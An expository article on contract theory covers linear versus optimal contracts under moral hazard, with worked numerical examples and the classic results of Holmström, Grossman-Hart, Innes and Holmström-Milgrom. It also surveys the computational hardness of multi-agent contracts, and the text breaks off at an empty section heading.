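# Linear Contracts for a Single Agent under Moral Hazard, and Why Contracts for Several Agents Are Harder to Compute

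## The delegation problem and what it means to compute a contract

Contract theory is the branch of microeconomics that studies how to pay people for work the payer cannot observe. In its central model, a principal hires an agent, who bears the cost of doing a job that benefits the principal. The principal sees the result but not the agent's actions, a problem economists call moral hazard, or hidden action. A contract sets in advance a payment for each result the principal might see. A linear contract, the simplest kind that gives the agent any reason to work, pays the agent a fixed share of whatever the principal earns.

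Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on contracts. Computer scientists came to the subject late, as Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) note in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*. They asked how long a computer needs to find the best contract and how much a principal loses by using a simple one.

Sales commission is a familiar example. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes a company that sells products with different profit margins through a salesperson who decides how hard to push each one. The company can count the orders but cannot see his effort. On a flat wage, he earns the same whether he calls on twenty customers or none, so the company depends on his goodwill. On commission, he earns more on average if he works more, but he may still get a lucky order in a month when he did little,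 or no orders in a month when he worked hard. If orders revealed effort exactly, the company could pay for effort and the difficulty would disappear.

### The model

The agent has a list of $n$ possible actions. Action $i$ costs him $c_i$, a sum of money that stands for his time and trouble, and leads by chance to one of $m$ outcomes. Outcome $j$ is worth $r_j$ to the principal, and action $i$ produces it with probability $q_{ij}$. Both parties know all these numbers when they agree on the contract. The principal's only ignorance concerns which action the agent then takes. (By custom the principal is "she" and the agent "he", which keeps the pronouns apart.)

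The expected reward of action $i$ is the average reward the principal collects if the agent takes it, $R_i = \sum_j q_{ij} r_j$. The action's welfare, $R_i - c_i$, is the two parties' combined gain. If the contract pays the agent $T_i$ on average when he takes action $i$, he nets $T_i - c_i$ and the principal nets $R_i - T_i$. These two amounts add up to the welfare whatever the payments are. Payments therefore affect the total gain only by influencing which action the agent chooses, and they also determine how that gain is divided.

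The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he takes an action in private. The outcome then occurs, the principal collects her reward, and she pays him the amount the contract specifies for that outcome. Since she moves first, she has to predict how he will react to each contract she might offer. His best response is the action with the highest expected payment minus cost.

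The standard model also assumes that both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about averages, so a sure 50 is as good to them as a coin flip between 0 and 100. One of the agent's actions is assumed to cost nothing, so he never loses by accepting a contract and the principal need not worry that he will refuse. Finally, when two actions are equally good for the agent, he takes the one the principal prefers. This last assumption raises the principal's payoff very little, because a tiny change in the payments would make the agent strictly prefer that action.

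The most important assumption is limited liability, which means that payments go only from the principal to the agent. A numerical example shows why the model needs it.

### A worked example

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses an example with three actions and three possible rewards, 0, 1 and 7. The middle columns of the table below give the probability of each reward.

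| | Cost $c$ | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 7 | Expected reward $R$ | Welfare $R - c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

For a salesperson, action 1 would be staying at home, action 2 an ordinary week and action 3 a hard one. The expected reward of action 2 is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 7 = 4$, and that of action 3 is $\tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac56 \cdot 7 = 6$. Action 3 produces the most welfare, so a principal who could watch the agent would ask for it, pay him his cost of 2 and keep 4.

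The principal cannot observe the agent's action. She can infer that he took action 1 if the reward is 0, but she cannot be sure which action he took if the reward is 1. Action 2 is three times as likely as action 3 to produce a reward of 1, but an agent who worked hard may have been unlucky.

Suppose the principal offers to pay 0, 1 and 3 for the rewards 0, 1 and 7. The agent's expected payment is 0 for action 1, 2 for action 2 and 8/3 for action 3. After subtracting his costs he nets 0, 1 and 2/3, so he takes action 2. The principal nets $4 - 2 = 2$, and their combined gain is 3. Action 3 would give a combined gain of 4, but the agent doesn't choose it because it raises his expected payment by only 2/3 and his cost by 1.

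Without limited liability, the principal could avoid this problem by selling the agent the project. She charges him 4, the highest welfare any action can produce, and lets him keep every reward. As a contract, this means payments of −4, −3 and 3. Action 3 now pays him 2 on average, which equals his cost, while action 2 would give him an expected loss of 1 and action 1 a loss of 4. He takes action 3, and she receives the full 4. At a price slightly below 4 he would come out ahead, so she need not rely on a tie. The hidden action no longer matters because the agent who chooses it also receives the rewards.

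This solution is unrealistic. As Dütting and colleagues point out, a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. In the example, an agent who works hard would still owe 3 one time in six. Limited liability rules out such contracts by forbidding negative payments.

Economists can also exclude them by allowing negative payments but assuming the agent is risk averse, so that he values a gamble at less than its average. A risk-averse agent would turn down the sale at a price of 4, because his average gain would be zero and he would face a real chance of loss. Much of the classic economic literature uses this approach, while work in computer science has mostly kept risk neutrality and imposed limited liability.

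### Paying a share

A linear contract has one adjustable number, the share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The principal pays the agent $\alpha r_j$ when the reward is $r_j$, so he expects $\alpha R_i$ from action $i$ and compares the actions by

$$\alpha R_i - c_i .$$

The agent compares actions only by their average rewards and costs. For a given average reward, the distribution over outcomes doesn't affect his choice or the principal's average payoff, which is $(1-\alpha) R_i$.

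At a share of 0.4 in the example, the agent nets 0 from action 1, $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$ from action 2 and $2.4 - 2 = 0.4$ from action 3. He takes action 2, and the principal keeps 60% of 4, or 2.4. At a share of 0.6 he nets 0, 1.4 and 1.6, so he switches to action 3. The principal now keeps 40% of 6, which is also 2.4, because the larger reward exactly offsets the agent's larger share. At a share of 1 the agent receives the whole reward, so he takes the action that maximizes total welfare, but the principal keeps nothing. Under a linear contract, raising the share can lead to a larger reward, but it leaves the principal a smaller fraction of it. The best share gives her 3 in this example, while the best contract of any shape gives her 3.5.

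### Easy and hard problems

A contract problem with three actions can be solved by hand, but computer scientists ask how the work grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For contracts, the input is the table of costs, rewards and probabilities, so its size depends on $n$, $m$ and the number of digits in the entries. Even for an input of size $s = 100$, an algorithm that takes $s^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^s$ steps needs about $10^{30}$.

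Computing the best contract is easy for one agent whose actions are written out in a list, whether the contract must be linear or can take any shape. Difficulty arises when the list is too long to write out. An agent who can take on any combination of 50 tasks has $2^{50}$ possible actions, more than a quadrillion, and a principal picking a team from 50 candidates has as many possible teams. In these problems a reward function $f$ replaces the table. The project either succeeds or fails, and $f(S)$ is the probability that it succeeds when the agent carries out the tasks in $S$, or when the people in $S$ work.

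The values of $f$, like the actions, are too numerous to list, so an algorithm has to learn about $f$ through queries. A value query returns $f(S)$ for a given set $S$. A demand query is more powerful. It takes a price for each task or person and returns a set $S$ that maximizes $f(S)$ minus the total price of $S$.

Researchers have two ways to show that such a problem is hard. One is to count queries. If the profitable contract depends on a set hidden among exponentially many candidates, and each answer eliminates only a few of them, then no algorithm can find the set quickly, whatever computation it does between queries. The other is to prove the problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In the Subset Sum problem, for example, the input is a list of whole numbers and a target, and the question is whether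 some of the numbers add up to the target exactly. Checking a proposed selection only requires adding up its numbers, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual proof translates each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) does this by converting a Subset Sum instance into a contract problem with two agents, in which the principal can make a positive profit only if some of the numbers add up to the target.

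A principal who cannot compute the best contract may still be able to compute a good one. The approximation factor is the optimal payoff divided by the payoff that the algorithm or simple contract guarantees, so a factor of 1 is optimal. In the worked example, the best linear contract has a factor of $3.5/3$, or about 1.17. A constant-factor approximation keeps the factor below a fixed number however large the problem grows.

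Some problems allow a better guarantee than that. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) lets the user choose any error $\varepsilon > 0$ and returns a solution worth at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the optimum, in polynomial time for each fixed $\varepsilon$. The power of $n$ in the running time may rise as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For example, a PTAS may take $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps, which is $10^{20}$ steps for $n = 100$ and an error of 10%. A fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS) must run in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. One that takes $n^2/\varepsilon$ steps needs only 100,000 for the same $n$ and error. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) also uses an intermediate notion, the efficient PTAS (EPTAS), in which a smaller error may multiply the running time by a factor, however large,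 but may not raise the power of $n$.

### What the hardness results assume

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ. Most researchers believe they do, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed P versus NP among the problems AI had not solved (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

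The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption, has been refuted. It said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every such bound. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm's exponent grows like $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which is slower than any fixed multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

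The new running times are still far above any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. They also do not carry over to every problem in NP. Computational Complexity notes that translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT increases the number of variables so much that the best known methods for Subset Sum still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

Many hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and have lost their support, but the main ones about contracts did not assume it. Dütting and colleagues survey the problem of choosing a team, which is NP-hard even when each member adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. Of the limits on approximation that they list, one assumes that P and NP differ, and the others are lower bounds on the number of queries an algorithm needs. Feldman and colleagues rule out a PTAS for a well-studied class of reward functions unless P equals NP,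 and their other impossibility results rest on limits to what an algorithm can learn from queries. Ezra and colleagues prove three hardness results for two agents. Two assume that P and NP differ, and the third is a query bound. A proof that P equals NP would invalidate the results that assume the opposite, but the query bounds would still hold.

This literature addresses two questions. The first is how good a linear contract is when there is a single agent. The example shows that it can fall short of the best contract, but linear pay is common in practice, so either the loss is usually small or linear pay has merits that the basic model omits. The second is why finding a linear contract is so much harder with several agents. With one agent, the principal sets a single share, and raising it never makes the agent choose an action with a lower expected reward. With several, she must set a share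 for each, and each agent's choice depends on what the others do.

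## The best contract of any shape, 1974 to 1991

Between 1974 and 1991, economists worked out how to find the best contract of any shape. In the worked example, that contract earns the principal more than any linear one. Economists began with risk-averse agents and asked what pay should depend on when nobody can see effort.

### Paying for evidence of effort

Early models wrote the result of the work as effort plus luck. In papers from 1974 and 1976, the economist James Mirrlees dropped luck from the notation and let the agent choose directly among probability distributions over results. Each row of the table in the worked example is one such distribution. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, used this approach to work out the form of the best contract.

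The answer is easiest to read when the agent has only two levels of effort. Let $f_H(x)$ and $f_L(x)$ be the probabilities of result $x$ under high and low effort, let $s(x)$ be the pay for that result, and let $u'(s)$ be the satisfaction the agent gets from one more unit of money when he already has $s$. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the condition that the best pay must satisfy if the principal wants high effort:

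$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. A risk-averse agent gets less out of extra money the more he has, so the left side rises with his pay. If a result is equally likely under both levels of effort, the bracket is zero and he gets a baseline wage that depends only on $\lambda$. He gets more than the baseline for a result that is more likely under high effort, and less for one that is more likely under low effort. His pay depends on the result only through the likelihood ratio, $f_H(x)/f_L(x)$, which measures how strongly the result points to high effort, and not directly on the value of $x$ to the principal.

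To see why, suppose the principal adds one unit to the pay for result $x$. This raises her expected payment by $f_H(x)$ and widens the gap between the agent's expected pay from high and low effort by $f_H(x) - f_L(x)$. Each unit of expected payment therefore widens the gap by $1 - f_L(x)/f_H(x)$, which is the bracket in the formula. The principal already knows which effort her contract induces, but she should still base pay on the ratio a statistician would use to infer effort from the result.

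In Holmström's 1979 example, a repairman's effort sets the average time before a machine breaks down. If the owner could observe his effort, she would pay a flat wage of 1/4. Because she can't, she pays $(1/4 + x/2)^2$ when the machine runs for time $x$. At the effort he chooses, the average running time is 1/2. He earns 1/16 if the machine breaks down immediately, 1/4 if it lasts exactly the average time, and 9/16 if it lasts twice the average.

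The same reasoning determines which other measurements belong in a contract. Holmström proved that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it gives information about the agent's action that the result does not, which economists call the informativeness principle. A noisy signal that meets this condition still helps, since the principal can give it a small weight. Suppose a homeowner's precautions make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much the burglar takes. The insurer then learns nothing about the precautions from the size of the loss, so the best policy charges a fixed deductible for any burglary and covers the rest. Likewise, when a natural disaster destroys a crop, farm workers paid a share of it should not bear any loss beyond ordinary risk sharing. Holmström added that the principle can fail if the principal restricts herself in advance to a narrow class of contracts,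 such as linear ones.

Mirrlees found that when luck follows a normal distribution, the principal can use very harsh penalties for very bad results to get as close as she likes to the outcome she would reach if she could observe effort. This works because very bad results are strong evidence of low effort. Holmström notes that the best contract can also pay less for a higher result. If business is either good or bad, and each state produces its own cluster of results, a fairly high result may mean that times were good and the agent slacked.

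### One program for each action

To derive his formula, Holmström replaced the requirement that the agent pick his best action with a weaker one, that a slight change from the intended effort must not help him. He left open whether this substitution was valid. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, pointed out that Mirrlees had shown it generally is not. An agent's payoff can have several peaks, and the weaker condition can hold at a lower peak as well as at the highest.

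Grossman and Hart compared each action with every alternative. Their method fixes one action, finds the cheapest payments that make the agent choose it, and records what the principal has left. It then does the same for every other action and keeps the best. For a risk-averse agent, finding the cheapest payments is a convex program, the minimization of a bowl-shaped function, which has no false minimum to get stuck in. With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability it is simpler still, a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. Writing $t_j$ for the payment on outcome $j$, the program for action $i$ is

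$$\min_{t}\ \sum_j q_{ij}t_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j q_{ij}t_j - c_i \;\ge\; \sum_j q_{kj}t_j - c_k \ \ \text{for every } k \ne i, \qquad t_j \ge 0 .$$

In the worked example, action 1 needs no payment and earns the principal nothing. Action 2 costs the agent 1, and the principal can induce it with an expected payment of 1, for instance by paying 2 when the reward is 7, which occurs half the time under that action. Her expected profit is $4 - 1 = 3$.

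Action 3 is harder, because the agent must prefer it to action 2 as well as to staying at home. The constraint against action 2 is

$$\tfrac16 t_1 + \tfrac56 t_7 - 2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12 t_1 + \tfrac12 t_7 - 1,$$

where the subscripts are now the rewards themselves. It simplifies to $t_7 - t_1 \ge 3$. The cheapest solution is to pay 3 on the reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is $\tfrac56 \cdot 3 = 2.5$, and the principal keeps $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$, the best of the three. The agent nets 0.5 from action 3 and 0.5 from action 2, and he settles the tie in her favour.

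A share of one half also gets him to take action 3, but it pays 0.5 on a reward of 1 and 3.5 on a reward of 7, an average of 3. The 0.5 payment costs money and also makes slacking more attractive, because a reward of 1 is more likely under action 2. The payment on a reward of 7 then has to be 0.5 higher to keep the gap at 3.

### Proving that no cheaper contract exists

Every linear program comes with a companion called its dual, which proves how good a solution can possibly be. Give a weight $w_k \ge 0$ to the constraint that stops the agent from switching to action $k$. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding them up gives

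$$\sum_j t_j \sum_{k\ne i} w_k (q_{ij} - q_{kj}) \;\ge\; \sum_{k \ne i} w_k (c_i - c_k).$$

Suppose the weights are small enough that the inner sum on the left never exceeds $q_{ij}$. Then the whole left side is at most the expected payment $\sum_j q_{ij}t_j$, and the right side is a floor below which that payment cannot fall. The dual program looks for the highest floor:

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{k\ne i} w_k (c_i - c_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k\ne i} w_k (q_{ij} - q_{kj}) \le q_{ij} \ \ \text{for every } j, \qquad w_k \ge 0 .$$

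If some contract induces the action, the highest floor equals the lowest payment. For action 3 in the example, the best weights are 2.5 on the constraint against action 2 and 0 on the constraint against action 1. They give a floor of $2.5 \cdot (2-1) = 2.5$, so no contract can induce action 3 for less than the 2.5 already found.

### Actions that no contract can induce

The principal cannot induce some actions, however much she pays. Suppose a salesperson closes a deal with probability 0.2 if he makes no effort, 0.5 if he makes a middling effort at a cost of 2, and 0.8 if he makes a full effort at a cost of 3. If he flipped a coin between no effort and full effort, he would also close the deal half the time, but at an average cost of only 1.5. Any contract would pay him the same on average either way, so he always does better with at least one of the two extremes than with middling effort.

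The general test goes back to *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (Hermalin and Katz, 1991), a paper mainly about renegotiating contracts. The principal can induce an action if and only if no random mixture of the other actions produces the same probabilities of outcomes at a lower average cost. The coin flip shows why such a mixture rules an action out, and the converse follows from linear programming duality.

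Suppose no contract induces action $i$. Then its program has no solution. The dual always has one, since all weights can be zero, and a theorem of linear programming says that in this situation the dual's objective can grow without limit. There must then be weights that can be scaled up forever without breaking a constraint, so that

$$\sum_{k\ne i} w_k(q_{ij} - q_{kj}) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_{k\ne i} w_k(c_i - c_k) > 0 .$$

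Each action's probabilities add up to 1, so the quantities in the first set of inequalities sum to exactly 0 over all outcomes. None of them is positive, so each must be 0. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights describe a mixture of the other actions with the same outcome probabilities as action $i$ and a lower average cost.

The test also shows that the principal may be able to induce fewer actions when she observes less. If she could tell only whether the reward in the worked example was zero, actions 2 and 3 would look identical to her. Action 2 costs the agent less, so no contract could induce action 3.

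### How long the computation takes

With $n$ actions and $m$ outcomes, the method solves $n$ linear programs, each with $m$ unknown payments and $n-1$ constraints on the agent's choice. Linear programs are solvable in polynomial time, so the method runs in polynomial time. Some optimal contract pays a positive amount on at most $n-1$ outcomes.

A running time polynomial in $n$ and $m$ can still be long when $m$ is enormous. *Contract Theory* (Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2019), a tutorial for computer scientists, gives the example of a website owner who pays a marketing agent to attract several types of visitor. An outcome is the set of types that turn up, so 30 types make about a billion outcomes. The program also needs every probability in the table, and few employers know them all.

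### What optimal contracts can look like

A reward in the model is both money for the principal to share and a signal of what the agent did. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen observe that the signal alone shapes the optimal contract, and that the two roles can conflict. Suppose an agent has one costly action, and some outcome has a 1% chance of occurring if he works and never occurs if he doesn't. If working costs him 3, the principal can pay him 300 when that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, even if that outcome is one of the least valuable to her. His expected pay then equals his cost, and she keeps all the welfare.

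*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* has an example where the payments are harder to interpret. Each of its four actions spreads its probability over neighbouring rewards, and each costlier action moves the spread one step up. The bottom row gives the optimal payments.

| | Cost | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
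| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2.99 |
| Action 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.89 |
| Optimal payment | | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The contract induces action 3 for an expected payment of 2.04, which leaves the principal 2.95 of the 2.99 that action 3 creates. It pays 3.93 for a reward of 5, about half as much for a reward of 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. A salesperson on these terms who had sold 5.2 would earn more by cancelling an order, a flaw that Dütting and colleagues also criticize.

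The payments fall for the highest rewards because of action 4. It costs the agent 0.2 more than action 3 and raises the expected reward by only 0.1, so the principal does not want the agent to take it. Only action 4 can produce 5.2, and it is more likely than action 3 to produce 5.1, so high payments for those rewards would lead the agent to choose it.

In this table, higher rewards are always better evidence of costlier actions, which economists call the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property guarantees that the best pay rises with the reward when there are two actions, but not when there are more. Dütting and colleagues prove that paying only for the highest reward is optimal if the property holds and welfare also rises with each costlier action. The worked example with rewards 0, 1 and 7 meets both conditions, so its optimal contract pays only for the 7. In this table, welfare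 drops from 2.99 to 2.89 at action 4, so their result does not apply.

The odd shape gains the principal very little. Suppose she instead pays a flat bonus of 2.2 whenever the reward is at least 5. Action 4 always yields at least 5, so the bonus exactly covers its cost, and every other action leaves the agent with zero or a loss. He takes action 4 and she keeps 2.89, only 2% less than the optimum. This is the best she can do with any contract whose payments never fall as the reward rises. A linear contract does much worse. The agent takes a costly action only if his share is at least about 0.67, which would leave her only 1.63, so her best choice is to offer him no share and keep 2.01, the reward when he takes no costly action.

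### Two outcomes: when a share is exactly optimal

If a project can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing to the principal, some linear contract is optimal among contracts of every shape.

To prove it, let $r$ be the value of success and $p_i$ the probability of success under action $i$. Take any contract that pays $t_S$ on success and $t_F$ on failure. There are two cases.

Suppose first that $t_S \ge t_F$. Subtracting $t_F$ from both payments lowers the agent's expected payment by $t_F$ whatever he does, so his ranking of the actions stays the same and the principal saves $t_F$. The new contract pays $b = t_S - t_F$ on success and nothing on failure. Because failure earns the principal nothing, this is a linear contract with $\alpha = b/r$. If $b$ exceeds $r$, the principal does at least as well by paying nothing, which is a linear contract with $\alpha = 0$.

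Now suppose that $t_S < t_F$, so that the contract rewards failure. Let the agent's choice be action $i$, and compare it with a free action, which succeeds with probability $p_0$. He prefers action $i$ only if

$$(p_0 - p_i)(t_F - t_S) \ge c_i \ge 0,$$

which means that the free action succeeds at least as often. If the principal pays nothing, he takes a free action, she gets at least $p_0 r$, and she saves the payments. A share of 0 is again at least as good as the contract she started with, which completes the proof.

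Suppose the salesperson from the earlier example has a single deal, worth 10, and can choose only full effort or none. He is willing to make full effort if $0.8b - 3 \ge 0.2b$, so the bonus $b$ must be at least 5, which is a share of 0.5. With a bonus of 5, his expected payment is 4, which leaves him 1 after the cost of effort. The principal's expected profit is $8 - 4 = 4$, compared with 2 if she pays nothing and he makes no effort. No contract of any shape earns her more than 4.

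In general, the required bonus is the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the probability of success, so it grows as effort becomes harder to distinguish from luck. If full effort raised the probability only to 0.6, the bonus would be $3/0.4 = 7.5$ and the principal would keep 1.5 on average. She would rather pay nothing and keep 2, although effort would raise total welfare from 2 to 3.

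The theorem does not hold if failure also yields a reward. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives another example, in which a free action always yields a reward of 1 and an action that costs the agent 4/3 always yields 3. The principal can infer the action from the reward, so she can pay 4/3 for a reward of 3 and nothing for a reward of 1, and keep 5/3. A linear contract must give the agent at least 2/3 of the reward to induce the costly action, because that action adds 2 to the reward. He then receives 2 and she keeps 1, which she could also earn by paying nothing. The best linear contract therefore earns her 1, compared with the optimal 5/3. The linear contract wastes money by paying the agent for the first unit of reward, which he would have produced for free. Paying him 2/3 of the reward above 1 would restore the optimum, much as a sales commission may start only above a quota.

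### When pay must never fall: Innes and debt

In 1990 Robert Innes asked which contract is best if the parties rule out payments like those in the six-outcome example. His agent is an entrepreneur who needs outside money, and his principal is the investor. Both are risk neutral, and the entrepreneur has limited liability. If higher profit is always better evidence of effort and there are no further restrictions, the best contract gives the entrepreneur nothing if profit is below some threshold and all of the profit if it is above. Under this contract, an entrepreneur who falls slightly short would borrow secretly to reach the threshold, and an investor who sees profit nearing it would gain by lowering the profit.

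Innes therefore required that the investor's take never fall as profits rise, so the entrepreneur's pay can grow by at most one unit for each extra unit of profit. The principal still wants to concentrate the entrepreneur's pay at the highest profits, where the evidence of effort is strongest. The steepest schedule the rule allows pays the entrepreneur nothing until profits reach some level $D$, then gives him all profits above $D$. The investor collects all profits up to $D$ and exactly $D$ when profits are higher, which is a debt with face value $D$. The entrepreneur's pay never falls as profits rise either, so he has no reason to destroy output.

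The optimal contract in the worked example has this form. The principal keeps 0, 1 and 4 from the rewards 0, 1 and 7, as she would if the agent owed her a debt of 4.

Later work found that the shape depends on details of the job. In *The form of incentive contracts* (2012), debt is optimal if the return to giving the agent incentives rises as circumstances improve, and a capped bonus is optimal if that return falls. Pure debt cannot explain why firms also sell shares. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) shows that with a capacity constraint, the optimal contract gives the investor debt and a fraction of the equity, so the entrepreneur's part includes a fixed share of what remains after the debt.

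None of these results explains why plain commissions and piece rates, which pay the same rate for every unit, are so common. If the best pay follows the likelihood ratio, its shape should vary from job to job. Holmström concluded in his lecture that similar likelihood ratios cannot explain the popularity of piece rates.

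## Linear pay as the exact optimum, and evidence from pay data, 1987 to 2022

Holmström and Paul Milgrom suspected that the older models gave the agent too little to do. In those models the principal can set a different payment for every possible result, while the agent chooses his effort only once. A real salesperson sees his orders come in and adjusts his effort as he goes. In 1987 Holmström and Milgrom found conditions under which the best contract for such an agent is a salary plus a fixed share of output.

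### What a target does to effort

Suppose the salesperson, for whom full effort costs 3 and raises the chance of closing a deal worth 10 from 0.2 to 0.8, works for two weeks with one possible deal in each. If he earns a bonus only for closing both deals, he stops working when the first falls through. If one deal is enough for the bonus, he stops once he has closed it. A commission of 5 per deal just covers the cost of full effort in either week, whatever happened in the other.

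Holmström describes the same behaviour at the end of a month. A salesperson who is far short of the target, or already past it, may push orders into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus.

A target can earn the principal more than a commission even if the salesperson sometimes stops working. If he is risk neutral and has limited liability, a bonus of 10 for closing both deals gets him to work in the first week, and in the second if he closed the first deal. The principal expects 1.48 deals and pays 6.4 on average, which leaves her 8.4. With the commission she expects 1.6 deals, pays 8 and keeps 8. She loses some sales with the target but saves more in pay. Holmström and Milgrom needed a different model to prove that a commission is exactly optimal.

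### The 1987 theorem

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) studies an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the amount he would pay to avoid a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. His utility from receiving $m$ and bearing a cost $c$ is $-e^{-r(m-c)}$, where $r$ measures his risk aversion. There is no limited liability.

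In the simplest version, the agent sells one unit or none in each of $T$ periods. He chooses his effort for each period after seeing all earlier results. The principal pays him at the end, and the payment may depend on the whole record of sales.

The argument runs backwards from the last period. Suppose the record so far has already earned the agent an amount $w$. If he now receives $b$ and bears a cost $c$, his utility is

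$$-e^{-r(w+b-c)} = e^{-rw}\cdot\left(-e^{-r(b-c)}\right).$$

The factor $e^{-rw}$ multiplies the agent's utility from every action he might take, so it does not change his choice or what the principal must pay to induce a given effort. She therefore faces the same problem after every possible record, and the same base pay and bonus for a sale are optimal each time.

In the second-to-last period, both parties know that the last period will be worth a fixed amount to each of them, whatever happens now. That amount therefore doesn't affect the problem, which is the same as in the last period. Repeating this argument for each earlier period gives a total payment of $T$ times the base pay, plus the bonus times the number of sales.

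Pay does not depend on the order of the sales. Holmström explains that the principal wants the same effort in every period, and the timing of sales does not help her to get it. She can therefore ignore the timing, even though she observes it, without violating the informativeness principle.

"Linear" has a wider meaning here than in the computing literature, since the agent receives a fixed salary, which may be negative, as well as a share.

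### From short periods to continuous time

In the continuous version of the model, the running total of profits follows a Brownian motion, which is the limit of many small random steps. The agent's effort sets its drift, or average rate of growth. Suppose there are 100 periods and the total moves up or down by 0.1 in each. If the agent's effort gives an upward step a probability of 0.55, the average gain is 0.01 per period and 1 overall. With 10,000 periods and steps of 0.01, a probability of 0.505 gives the same average overall gain. The variance of the final total is close to 1 in both cases.

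As the periods get shorter, each step becomes weaker evidence of effort, so the principal does not see the extreme, highly informative results that a finely tuned contract depends on.

Under the optimal contract, the agent chooses a constant drift, so the final total is normally distributed with his effort as the mean. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the principal can find this contract by solving a much easier problem, in which the agent chooses once, luck is normally distributed, and pay must be linear.

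### What the proof needs

The agent's wealth must not affect his choices, and *Tractability in Incentive Contracting* (Edmans and Gabaix, 2009) separates two ways it could. First, an agent who has had good results is richer and may mind risk less, so the principal would want to adjust his bonus. Exponential utility removes this effect. Second, extra money means less to a richer agent, so if the cost of effort is tiredness, the same commission gets less work out of him. Holmström and Milgrom avoid this by making the cost a sum of money, which also matters less to him when he is richer. Both assumptions are restrictive, because many people become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer, and much effort involves no spending.

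Conditions must also stay the same from period to period. If deals are easier to close in December, the cheapest bonus that makes the agent work is different in December, so his bonus for a sale should depend on its date.

The result requires that the agent can adjust continuously. Edmans and Gabaix report a 2000 result by Holger Müller that linear contracts are not optimal if the agent can change the drift only at fixed dates, even if the dates are so numerous that the model closely resembles continuous time. Between two dates the agent makes a single choice and luck is normally distributed, and in that case the penalty contracts described below do much better than linear pay.

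Even when these conditions hold, optimal pay need not be linear in profits if a period can end in more than two ways. *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision* (Hellwig and Schmidt, 2001) distinguishes pay that is linear in profits from pay that is linear in "accounts", each of which counts how often one kind of result has occurred. Suppose a week can bring a profit of 0, 1 or 2. Under the theorem, each weekly result has its own payment, and total pay is the sum of these payments. Two weeks with a profit of 1 need not pay the same as one week with 0 and one with 2, although the total profit is 2 in both cases. With only two possible results per period, as in the sales example, the number of sales determines the total profit, so pay that is linear in accounts is also linear in profits.

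Holmström and Milgrom derived pay that is linear in profits for continuous time by assuming that the principal sees only the path of total profits. This argument does not carry over directly to separate periods, however short, because a principal who sees the path can subtract the previous period's total from the current one and work out which result occurred.

Hellwig and Schmidt closed the gap by also assuming that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can secretly destroy profits before she sees it. Pay that is linear in total profits is then approximately optimal when the periods are short. They also point out that Holmström and Milgrom motivated linear pay by the agent's ability to manipulate information but did not use manipulation in most of their proofs.

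### How large the share should be

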